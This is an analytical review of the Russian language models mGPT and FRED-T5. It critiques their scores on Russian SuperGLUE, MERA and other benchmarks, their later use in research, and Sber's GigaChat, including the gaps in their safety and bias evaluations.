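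In RWSD, a model must work out what a pronoun refers to. Nearly every model in the results table scores exactly 66.9, while people score 84.0. In a note under the prompt templates, the authors explain that the task was too hard, so they submitted the most common answer, "False", for every question. The RWSD scores therefore don't measure the models' ability.

Some of the other tasks can be partly solved without understanding the text. *Unreasonable Effectiveness of Rule-Based Heuristics in Solving Russian SuperGLUE Tasks* (2021) tested simple rules that exploit statistical patterns in the data. On RCB, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, the rules reached an F1 of 40.1 and ruRoBERTa-large barely beat them with 40.9. FRED-T5-XL scored 51.1, so it must be doing more than applying such rules, but it is still far below the human score of 68.0. The rules failed on MuSeRC, on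 RuCoS (another reading task) and on PARus, which asks for the more likely cause or effect. PARus is therefore one of the more informative tasks. FRED-T5-XL got 81.8% of it right, compared with 98.2% for people.

### Acceptable sentences and inappropriate messages

In the RuCoLA test, a model decides whether a sentence is acceptable Russian. Some sentences come from linguistics publications and some from language models. ruRoBERTa-large got 80.8% right, Yandex's RuLeanALBERT 80.0%, FRED-T5-XL 77.4% and FRED-T5-large 75.8%, compared with 84.1% for people. ruRoBERTa-large has a fifth of FRED-T5-XL's parameters, but its higher score is not too surprising, since it is an encoder and encoders suit classification. Zmitrovich and colleagues ran FRED-T5 only once, while ruRoBERTa's score is an average over ten runs. The accuracy of ruT5-large varied by 3.8 points between runs, so a single run isn't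 very reliable.

The second classification test uses messages that touch on crime, body shaming, sexism and other sensitive topics. The model has to identify the inappropriate ones, which could harm the sender's reputation.

| Model | F1 |
|---|---|
| FRED-T5-XL | 82.9 |
| ruRoBERTa-large | 82.4 |
| FRED-T5-large | 82.1 |
| mT5-large | 77.3 |
| ruT5-large | 75.2 |
| mGPT 1.3B | 64.8 |
| ruGPT-3-large | 64.4 |

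The top three are too close to rank because ruRoBERTa-large's score varies by about a point between runs. Both FRED-T5 models beat ruT5-large by about 7 points, a much larger margin than on Russian SuperGLUE.

The paper says that encoders and decoder-only models performed on par here, but its table shows a gap of about 15 points. Perhaps the team meant encoder-decoder models. The test was also hardly fair to mGPT and ruGPT-3, because the team didn't fine-tune them. Instead, it classified each message by the probability the model assigned to it, with a cut-off chosen on the training data. That makes some sense for detecting bad grammar, but less for detecting sexist remarks, which can be written in perfectly ordinary Russian.

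### Summaries, simpler sentences and politer messages

The team fine-tuned all the models, including the GPT-style ones, for the three writing tasks, so these comparisons are more even. Their weak point is the scoring, which is entirely automatic.

FRED-T5 did best at summarizing news articles from the Russian site Gazeta. The main measure, ROUGE-L, is based on the longest sequence of words that a summary shares with a reference summary, in the same order but not necessarily side by side. FRED-T5-XL scored 22.9, FRED-T5-large 22.5, ruT5-large 20.1, ruGPT-3-large 19.7 and mT5-large 17.8. FRED-T5-XL also led on the other four measures. The authors also read the outputs and found that the ruGPT-3 models tended to copy parts of the article, while ruT5 and FRED-T5 wrote more plausible summaries. They didn't publish counts of factual errors, which matter more than word overlap to anyone relying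 on a summary.

The simplification results are almost useless for ranking the models. The models had to rewrite a complicated sentence in simpler words, and were scored with SARI, which measures which words they added, deleted and kept. On the private test set, FRED-T5-large scored 43.4 and FRED-T5-XL 43.3, but returning the original sentence unchanged scored 43.9, more than any model. On the public set, only FRED-T5-large beat the unchanged sentence, by 0.05 points. People scored about 66. The models had mostly learned to copy. On a separate measure of similarity between input and output, where 1 means identical, both FRED-T5 models scored 0.99 or 1.0. Zmitrovich and colleagues noticed the problem and concluded that simplification needs human judges.

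In detoxification, the model rewrites an abusive message politely while keeping its meaning. The "joint" score is the product of automatic ratings for politeness, similarity to the original and fluency.

| | Polite | Similar | Fluent | Joint | Overlap with reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRED-T5-XL | 82.3 | 82.1 | 85.3 | 58.5 | 58.1 |
| FRED-T5-large | 81.9 | 81.8 | 84.8 | 57.8 | 57.6 |
| mT5-large | 77.4 | 84.5 | 86.1 | 56.7 | 56.9 |
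| ruT5-large | 78.8 | 81.6 | 83.2 | 54.4 | 56.8 |
| People | 85.0 | 72.0 | 78.0 | 49.0 | 77.0 |
| Message left unchanged | 24.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 24.0 | 56.0 |

FRED-T5-XL beats people by 9.5 points on the joint score, and the authors conclude that their models match human performance. That conclusion is hard to believe. People lose points mainly on similarity, probably because they rephrase more freely, but a good polite version of an insult often needs quite different words. People do better at the main task, removing the abuse. They also lead by 19 points on overlap with reference rewrites, where FRED-T5-XL scores only 2 points more than the unedited abusive messages. The politeness rating is also unreliable, since it accepts 24% of the original messages as polite.

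### Safety and misuse

Detecting inappropriate messages and cleaning up abusive ones are useful skills for moderation, but neither test measures how often FRED-T5 produces insults, stereotypes or false claims in its own writing, and Zmitrovich and colleagues don't report this. They could have done a rough check for abuse fairly easily by applying their existing automatic rating for abusive text to the models' continuations of harmless prompts.

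The authors say they paid special attention to filtering harmful content from the training text, but they don't describe what they removed or how much. They acknowledge that the web text still contains stereotypes and biases. They also oppose using the models for censorship, disinformation, dehumanizing portrayals of people or their beliefs, and discriminatory content, but this statement has no legal force because neither the MIT license nor the Apache 2.0 license forbids any of these uses.

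Zmitrovich and colleagues advise developers to run safety evaluations for their own application before deploying any of the models. They say this is because standard academic tests can't cover every situation, and because they lacked peer-reviewed resources for some of the most relevant ones, such as detecting social bias, stereotypes and hate speech.

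## How others used and tested the models, 2022 to 2026

### mGPT in other people's research

BLOOM is a multilingual open-weight model with 176 billion parameters. Its makers compared it with several other models, including mGPT 1.3B, on SuperGLUE, the English benchmark on which Russian SuperGLUE is based. Without fine-tuning any of them, they gave each model the questions in five different wordings, with either no solved examples or one.

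Shliazhko and colleagues describe mGPT's results as comparable to the much larger models'. Without examples, mGPT scored above chance, and with one example it matched GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters. *BLOOM* (2022) reports that only T0, a model already trained on many prompted tasks, performed strongly. If models a hundred times larger than mGPT also did poorly, I don't think matching them is much of an achievement.

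Shliazhko and colleagues also point to a strong score on Winogender, a set of sentences designed to reveal gender bias. But they don't report whether the model's answers change when "he" becomes "she", so the score doesn't establish that the model is unbiased.

A team at Koç University in Istanbul got much better results from mGPT by training with it. They entered a 2022 competition on grammar in eight languages, counting Hebrew twice (with and without vowel marks). In the analysis task, the system receives a clause such as "I will give him to her" and must return the verb "give" plus labels for the tense and for the person, number and gender of everyone involved. Acikgoz, Chubakov and colleagues (2022) used prefix-tuning in *Transformers on Multilingual Clause-Level Morphology*. This method resembles the P-tuning of YaLM and also leaves the model unchanged.

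With 10,000 training examples per language, the team's mGPT system achieved an average F1 of 94.2, against 84.5 for the organizers' mT5 baseline. The team won all three tasks in the competition but used mGPT only for this one. For the other two, which involve producing clauses, it trained small models from scratch.

The weakest result was for Hebrew without vowel marks, where F1 was 82.1 and only 36% of answers were completely right. Acikgoz and colleagues blame the small amount of Hebrew in mGPT's training text, but that can't fully explain the result, because Hebrew with vowel marks scored 92.8. A likelier cause seems to be that many words are ambiguous without their vowels.

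In mGPT's own tagging test, with four examples in a prompt, the same model labelled only 24% of words correctly. The tasks are different, and a model can learn a lot from 10,000 examples. But the Koç team found that mGPT worked better than English-only GPT models, so its multilingual pretraining must have helped.

### Predicting how long people look at a word

Psychologists have used mGPT for something its makers never tested. According to surprisal theory, people take longer to read a word when it is harder to predict from the words before it. The surprisal of a word is

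`surprisal(w) = −log₂ p(w | preceding words)`

so a word with a probability of 1/4 has a surprisal of 2 bits, and one with a probability of 1/32 has 5 bits. Most of the evidence for the theory came from English. Wilcox, Pimentel and colleagues (2023), in *Testing the Predictions of Surprisal Theory in 11 Languages*, took the probabilities from mGPT and compared them with eye-tracking records of people reading the same 12 articles in their own languages.

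They first predicted reading times from the length and frequency of each word and the two before it. Adding surprisal, calculated from mGPT's probabilities, significantly improved predictions on held-back data in all 11 languages, both for the time readers spent on a word at first pass and for the total time. Small single-language models that the team trained for comparison gave less consistent results. Each extra bit of surprisal added about 2 to 4 milliseconds to reading time, so the 5-bit word above would take about 6 to 12 milliseconds longer than the 2-bit one.

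Wilcox and colleagues made good use of mGPT because they needed only probabilities, in many languages, from a single model. They had eye-tracking data for Estonian but left it out because mGPT didn't support the language. That agrees with the training table from 2022 but conflicts with the language list in the journal version of the mGPT paper.

### Tools built on FRED-T5

Developers have mostly used FRED-T5 as a base for fine-tuning. One team entered the 2023 WebNLG challenge with it, generating Russian sentences from structured facts. The RussianNLP group published a summarizer based on it, and Sber's SAGE project fine-tuned it to correct spelling. All of these tasks turn one text into another, so they use both the model's encoder and its decoder.

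FRIDA, a text-embedding model from Sber's own group, uses only the encoder of FRED-T5. It converts each text into a list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. A search program can then compare a question with thousands of documents by comparing their lists.

### MERA: testing by prompt alone

MERA (Fenogenova, Chervyakov and colleagues, 2024) is a Russian benchmark that tests models without fine-tuning. It has 21 tasks, from common sense and arithmetic to programming and school exams. Seventeen count towards the total score, and the other four, on ethics and abusive language, are reported separately.

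The organizers wrote between 4 and 15 prompts for most tasks and assigned one to each question in advance, so that every model gets the same wording. They also fixed the number of solved examples shown to the model, from none to five. For tasks with a closed set of answers, the software picks the answer with the highest probability under the model, as in mGPT's multiple-choice tests. For other tasks, the model writes its answer. The organizers keep the correct answers to the scored tests private so that developers can't train on them.

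An industry and research group called AI Alliance Russia leads the project, but most of the paper's authors worked at SaluteDevices. Fenogenova and Maria Tikhonova also co-wrote the mGPT and FRED-T5 papers. This is therefore not an independent test, though the results hardly flatter Sber:

| Model | MERA total |
|---|---|
| People | 88.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 40.0 |
| Llama 2 13B | 36.8 |
| ruGPT-3.5 13B | 20.8 |
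| Random answers | 20.5 |
| mGPT 1.3B | 19.8 |
| mGPT 13B | 19.6 |
| FRED-T5-large | 19.4 |
| FRED-T5-XL | 19.1 |

All four models scored slightly below random answers. One reason is that they often gave the same answer to every question, which lowers their scores on some of MERA's measures. RCB, the test of whether one sentence follows from another, has three possible answers. If all three are equally common, a model that always chooses the same one is right 33.3% of the time. Its F1 is 50 for that answer and 0 for the other two, which averages 16.7. Both mGPT models and FRED-T5-XL scored exactly 33.3 for accuracy and 16.7 for average F1. Random answers scored about 36 on both measures.

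### Why FRED-T5 scores 75.2 on one benchmark and 19.1 on another

Part of the difference is that MERA has harder tasks. Russian SuperGLUE has no arithmetic or programming, and FRED-T5-XL scored zero on both in MERA. But the benchmarks share some tasks, and MERA also includes a version of the detoxification task from the FRED-T5 paper:

| Task | FRED-T5-XL, fine-tuned | FRED-T5-XL, prompted in MERA | Random answers in MERA |
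|---|---|---|---|
| PARus (cause or effect), accuracy | 81.8 | 49.8 | 48.2 |
| RCB (does one sentence follow?), F1 | 51.1 | 16.7 | 36.0 |
| Detoxification, joint score | 58.5 | 12.4 | 38.2 |

The fine-tuned FRED-T5 had already trained on solved questions of the same kind. In MERA, FRED-T5 without fine-tuning had to work out the task from an instruction, though its pretraining consisted entirely of filling gaps and continuing texts. It may also have lacked its usual prefix, such as LM or SC1, because MERA's organizers wrote their prompts without regard to any model's design and don't mention adding the prefixes. Rerunning the test with the LM prefix would be an easy way to find out how much this matters.

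The format can't fully explain the low scores, because Mistral 7B and Llama 2 13B also had no training in following instructions and did far better overall. On simple arithmetic with five solved examples, Mistral got 95.0% right, mGPT 13B 2.3% and FRED-T5-XL 0%. These scores reflect a real weakness in the two Sber models. Near-chance scores on PARus, which came with no examples, are weak evidence about any of these models, since Mistral scored only 51.8% there.

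The MERA page for *mGPT 13B* lists a context length of 2,048 tokens for the test, four times the length of the sequences the model trained on. This may have hurt its results on long prompts with several examples, although mGPT also failed on short prompts.

### Honesty, hate speech and ethics

MERA's four separate tasks are the closest either model has come to a safety evaluation outside its original paper. In one of them, ruHHH, the model chooses the more honest, helpful or harmless of two replies. The last two rows below come from *GigaChat Family* (2025), a paper on Sber's newer chat models.

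| Correct choices, % | Honest | Helpful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| mGPT 13B | 49.2 | 47.5 | 46.6 |
| FRED-T5-large | 49.2 | 45.8 | 46.6 |
| FRED-T5-XL | 50.8 | 47.5 | 50.0 |
| GigaChat-A3B-instruct | 68.9 | 78.0 | 75.9 |
| People | 70.5 | 79.7 | 94.8 |

The older models are all about as accurate as a coin toss. The scores of FRED-T5-XL and mGPT 13B differ by three questions out of 178.

MERA breaks its hate-speech results down by target. mGPT 13B was right on 68.6% of the items about men, 59.5% of those about nationalities, 58.8% for LGBT people, 51.9% for women and 28.6% for migrants. ai-forever's FRED-T5-XL matches mGPT 13B's score exactly in every group, and MERA's *FRED-T5 large 820M* (2024) lists the same scores for the smaller model. Since two differently built models trained on different text are unlikely to make identical mistakes, all three almost certainly gave one constant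 answer, and the percentages record how often that answer was correct. The low score for migrants is therefore not good evidence that mGPT 13B has a particular problem with that group.

The overall score also fits this. Seven of the 19 models in the MERA paper scored 54.3%, or 144 correct answers on 265 items. The figure for migrants is probably based on only seven items, with two correct answers.

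The ethics task asks whether an action in a text is correct, good or ethical. MERA then compares the model's yes-or-no answers with human labels for five norms: virtue, law, morality, justice and utilitarianism. It uses the Matthews correlation coefficient:

`MCC = (TP·TN − FP·FN) / √((TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN))`

TP and TN count the correct "yes" and "no" answers, and FP and FN count the wrong ones. A perfect match gives 1 (100 in MERA's tables), and no relationship gives 0. If a model always answers "yes", TN and FN are both zero, so the top and bottom of the fraction are also zero, and the software reports 0 by convention. FRED-T5-XL and FRED-T5-large score 0 for all fifteen combinations of question and norm, which again suggests a constant answer.

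mGPT 13B did vary its answers, with scores between −10.6 and 7.4, while people scored between 66.5 and 88.0. Its lowest score was for justice on the "correct" question, and its highest was also for justice, on the "good" question. The smaller mGPT scored between 3.0 and 12.0. It would be a mistake to infer that the larger model has worse morals. The scores are close to zero, they change sign with the wording, and the random baseline itself ranged from −5.3 to 4.4.

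We can learn about a model's values from questions like these only if we have evidence that it understands them. For example, it should give the same judgment when the tester rewords the question or swaps the order of the options. Even then, as with mGPT's earlier hate-speech test, the result would show how well the model judges texts, not what it writes.

In the detoxification task, which does involve writing, only 27.7% of FRED-T5-XL's rewrites passed the automatic politeness check, compared with 82.3% after fine-tuning in Sber's earlier test. The rewrites bore little resemblance to the original messages, so many may have been garbled rather than abusive. Outsiders can't check this because MERA doesn't publish the models' outputs.

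### mGPT against newer small models

By 2025, researchers used mGPT mainly as an old baseline. *Multilingual Language Model Pretraining using Machine-translated Data* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) compared it with other small models, giving each model five solved examples. Global-MMLU contains exam-style questions with four options, so guessing gets 25%. The other column shows the average score on tests of common sense, reading and school science.

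| Accuracy, % | Global-MMLU, 9 languages | Other tests, 10 languages |
|---|---|---|
| mGPT 1.3B | 25.2 | 37.7 |
| BLOOM 1.1B | 26.5 | 38.8 |
| Llama 3.2 1.3B | 28.0 | 42.2 |
| Gemma 2.6B | 34.3 | 45.7 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 47.3 | 44.4 |

Qwen2.5 is slightly larger than mGPT but was trained on 18 trillion tokens, about forty times as many. It outscores mGPT on Global-MMLU by 34.1 points in English (59.4 against 25.3) but by only 6.5 in Swahili (30.6 against 24.1).

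Some of the gap may come from training on multiple-choice questions. Wang and colleagues' own model scored 26.5 on Global-MMLU, then 32.3 after further training on a mixture that included code, multiple-choice questions generated from web pages, and other question-answer pairs. They added all of this together, so the effect of the multiple-choice format alone is unclear.

On the other tests mGPT is behind by less, and in Swahili it narrowly beats Qwen2.5, 39.0 to 38.0. It also scored 74.0% on a French grammar test, against 71.4% for Qwen2.5, a difference of about three questions. The comparison includes only one language from the former Soviet Union, Russian, so it doesn't show whether Qwen2.5 would also beat mGPT in Bashkir or Yakut, the languages for which someone might still choose mGPT.

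### A better way to compare languages

mGPT was still useful to researchers in August 2026, partly because its makers had documented its training text. *Apples to Apples?* (2026), by researchers at Georgetown University and EleutherAI, asks which measures allow a fair comparison of a model's ability across languages. The team chose mGPT, BLOOM and XGLM because they could predict from the training data which languages each model ought to handle best. They then checked whether each measure gave that order for Arabic, English, Russian and Chinese.

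Perplexity failed as a way to compare languages in one study, which names the mGPT paper among those that report perplexity across languages. BLOOM had seen very little Russian, yet Russian was its best language by perplexity because its tokenizer cuts Russian into very small pieces. In a separate experiment with 50 single-language models, the correlation between perplexity and the number of tokens was −0.93, so more tokens went with seemingly better scores.

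The measure that worked was the sum of −log p over sentences with the same meaning, without dividing by anything. For a sentence about a cat on a sofa, this sum was 5.545 whether the tokenizer split it into four pieces or six. The measure requires translations of the same text, and the rankings stabilized only at around 500 sentences. Many small languages have no such collection, but where one exists, this sum would be a much better test of mGPT than the published perplexities.

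### GigaChat

Sber's later GigaChat models are chat assistants, trained to follow instructions and to produce better answers. *GigaChat Family* describes them as built from scratch and mentions FRED-T5 only as earlier work, so there is no basis for calling GigaChat its descendant. The open version has 20 billion parameters but uses only about 3.3 billion for each token, because it activates only a few of its many small sub-networks at a time. It was trained on 9.5 trillion tokens and can handle about 131,000 tokens at once, compared with mGPT's 512.

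Sber released three GigaChat models with open weights under the MIT licence, but offers its stronger ones only as a service. On a later version of MERA, the open GigaChat-A3B-instruct scored 51.2, compared with 67.0 for GigaChat 2 MAX and 85.2 for people.

GigaChat doesn't replace mGPT for small languages. Its web training text is 64% English and 26% Russian, while Kazakh and Uzbek together make up less than 0.06%. The GigaChat paper lists no web text in Tuvan, Chuvash or Yakut.
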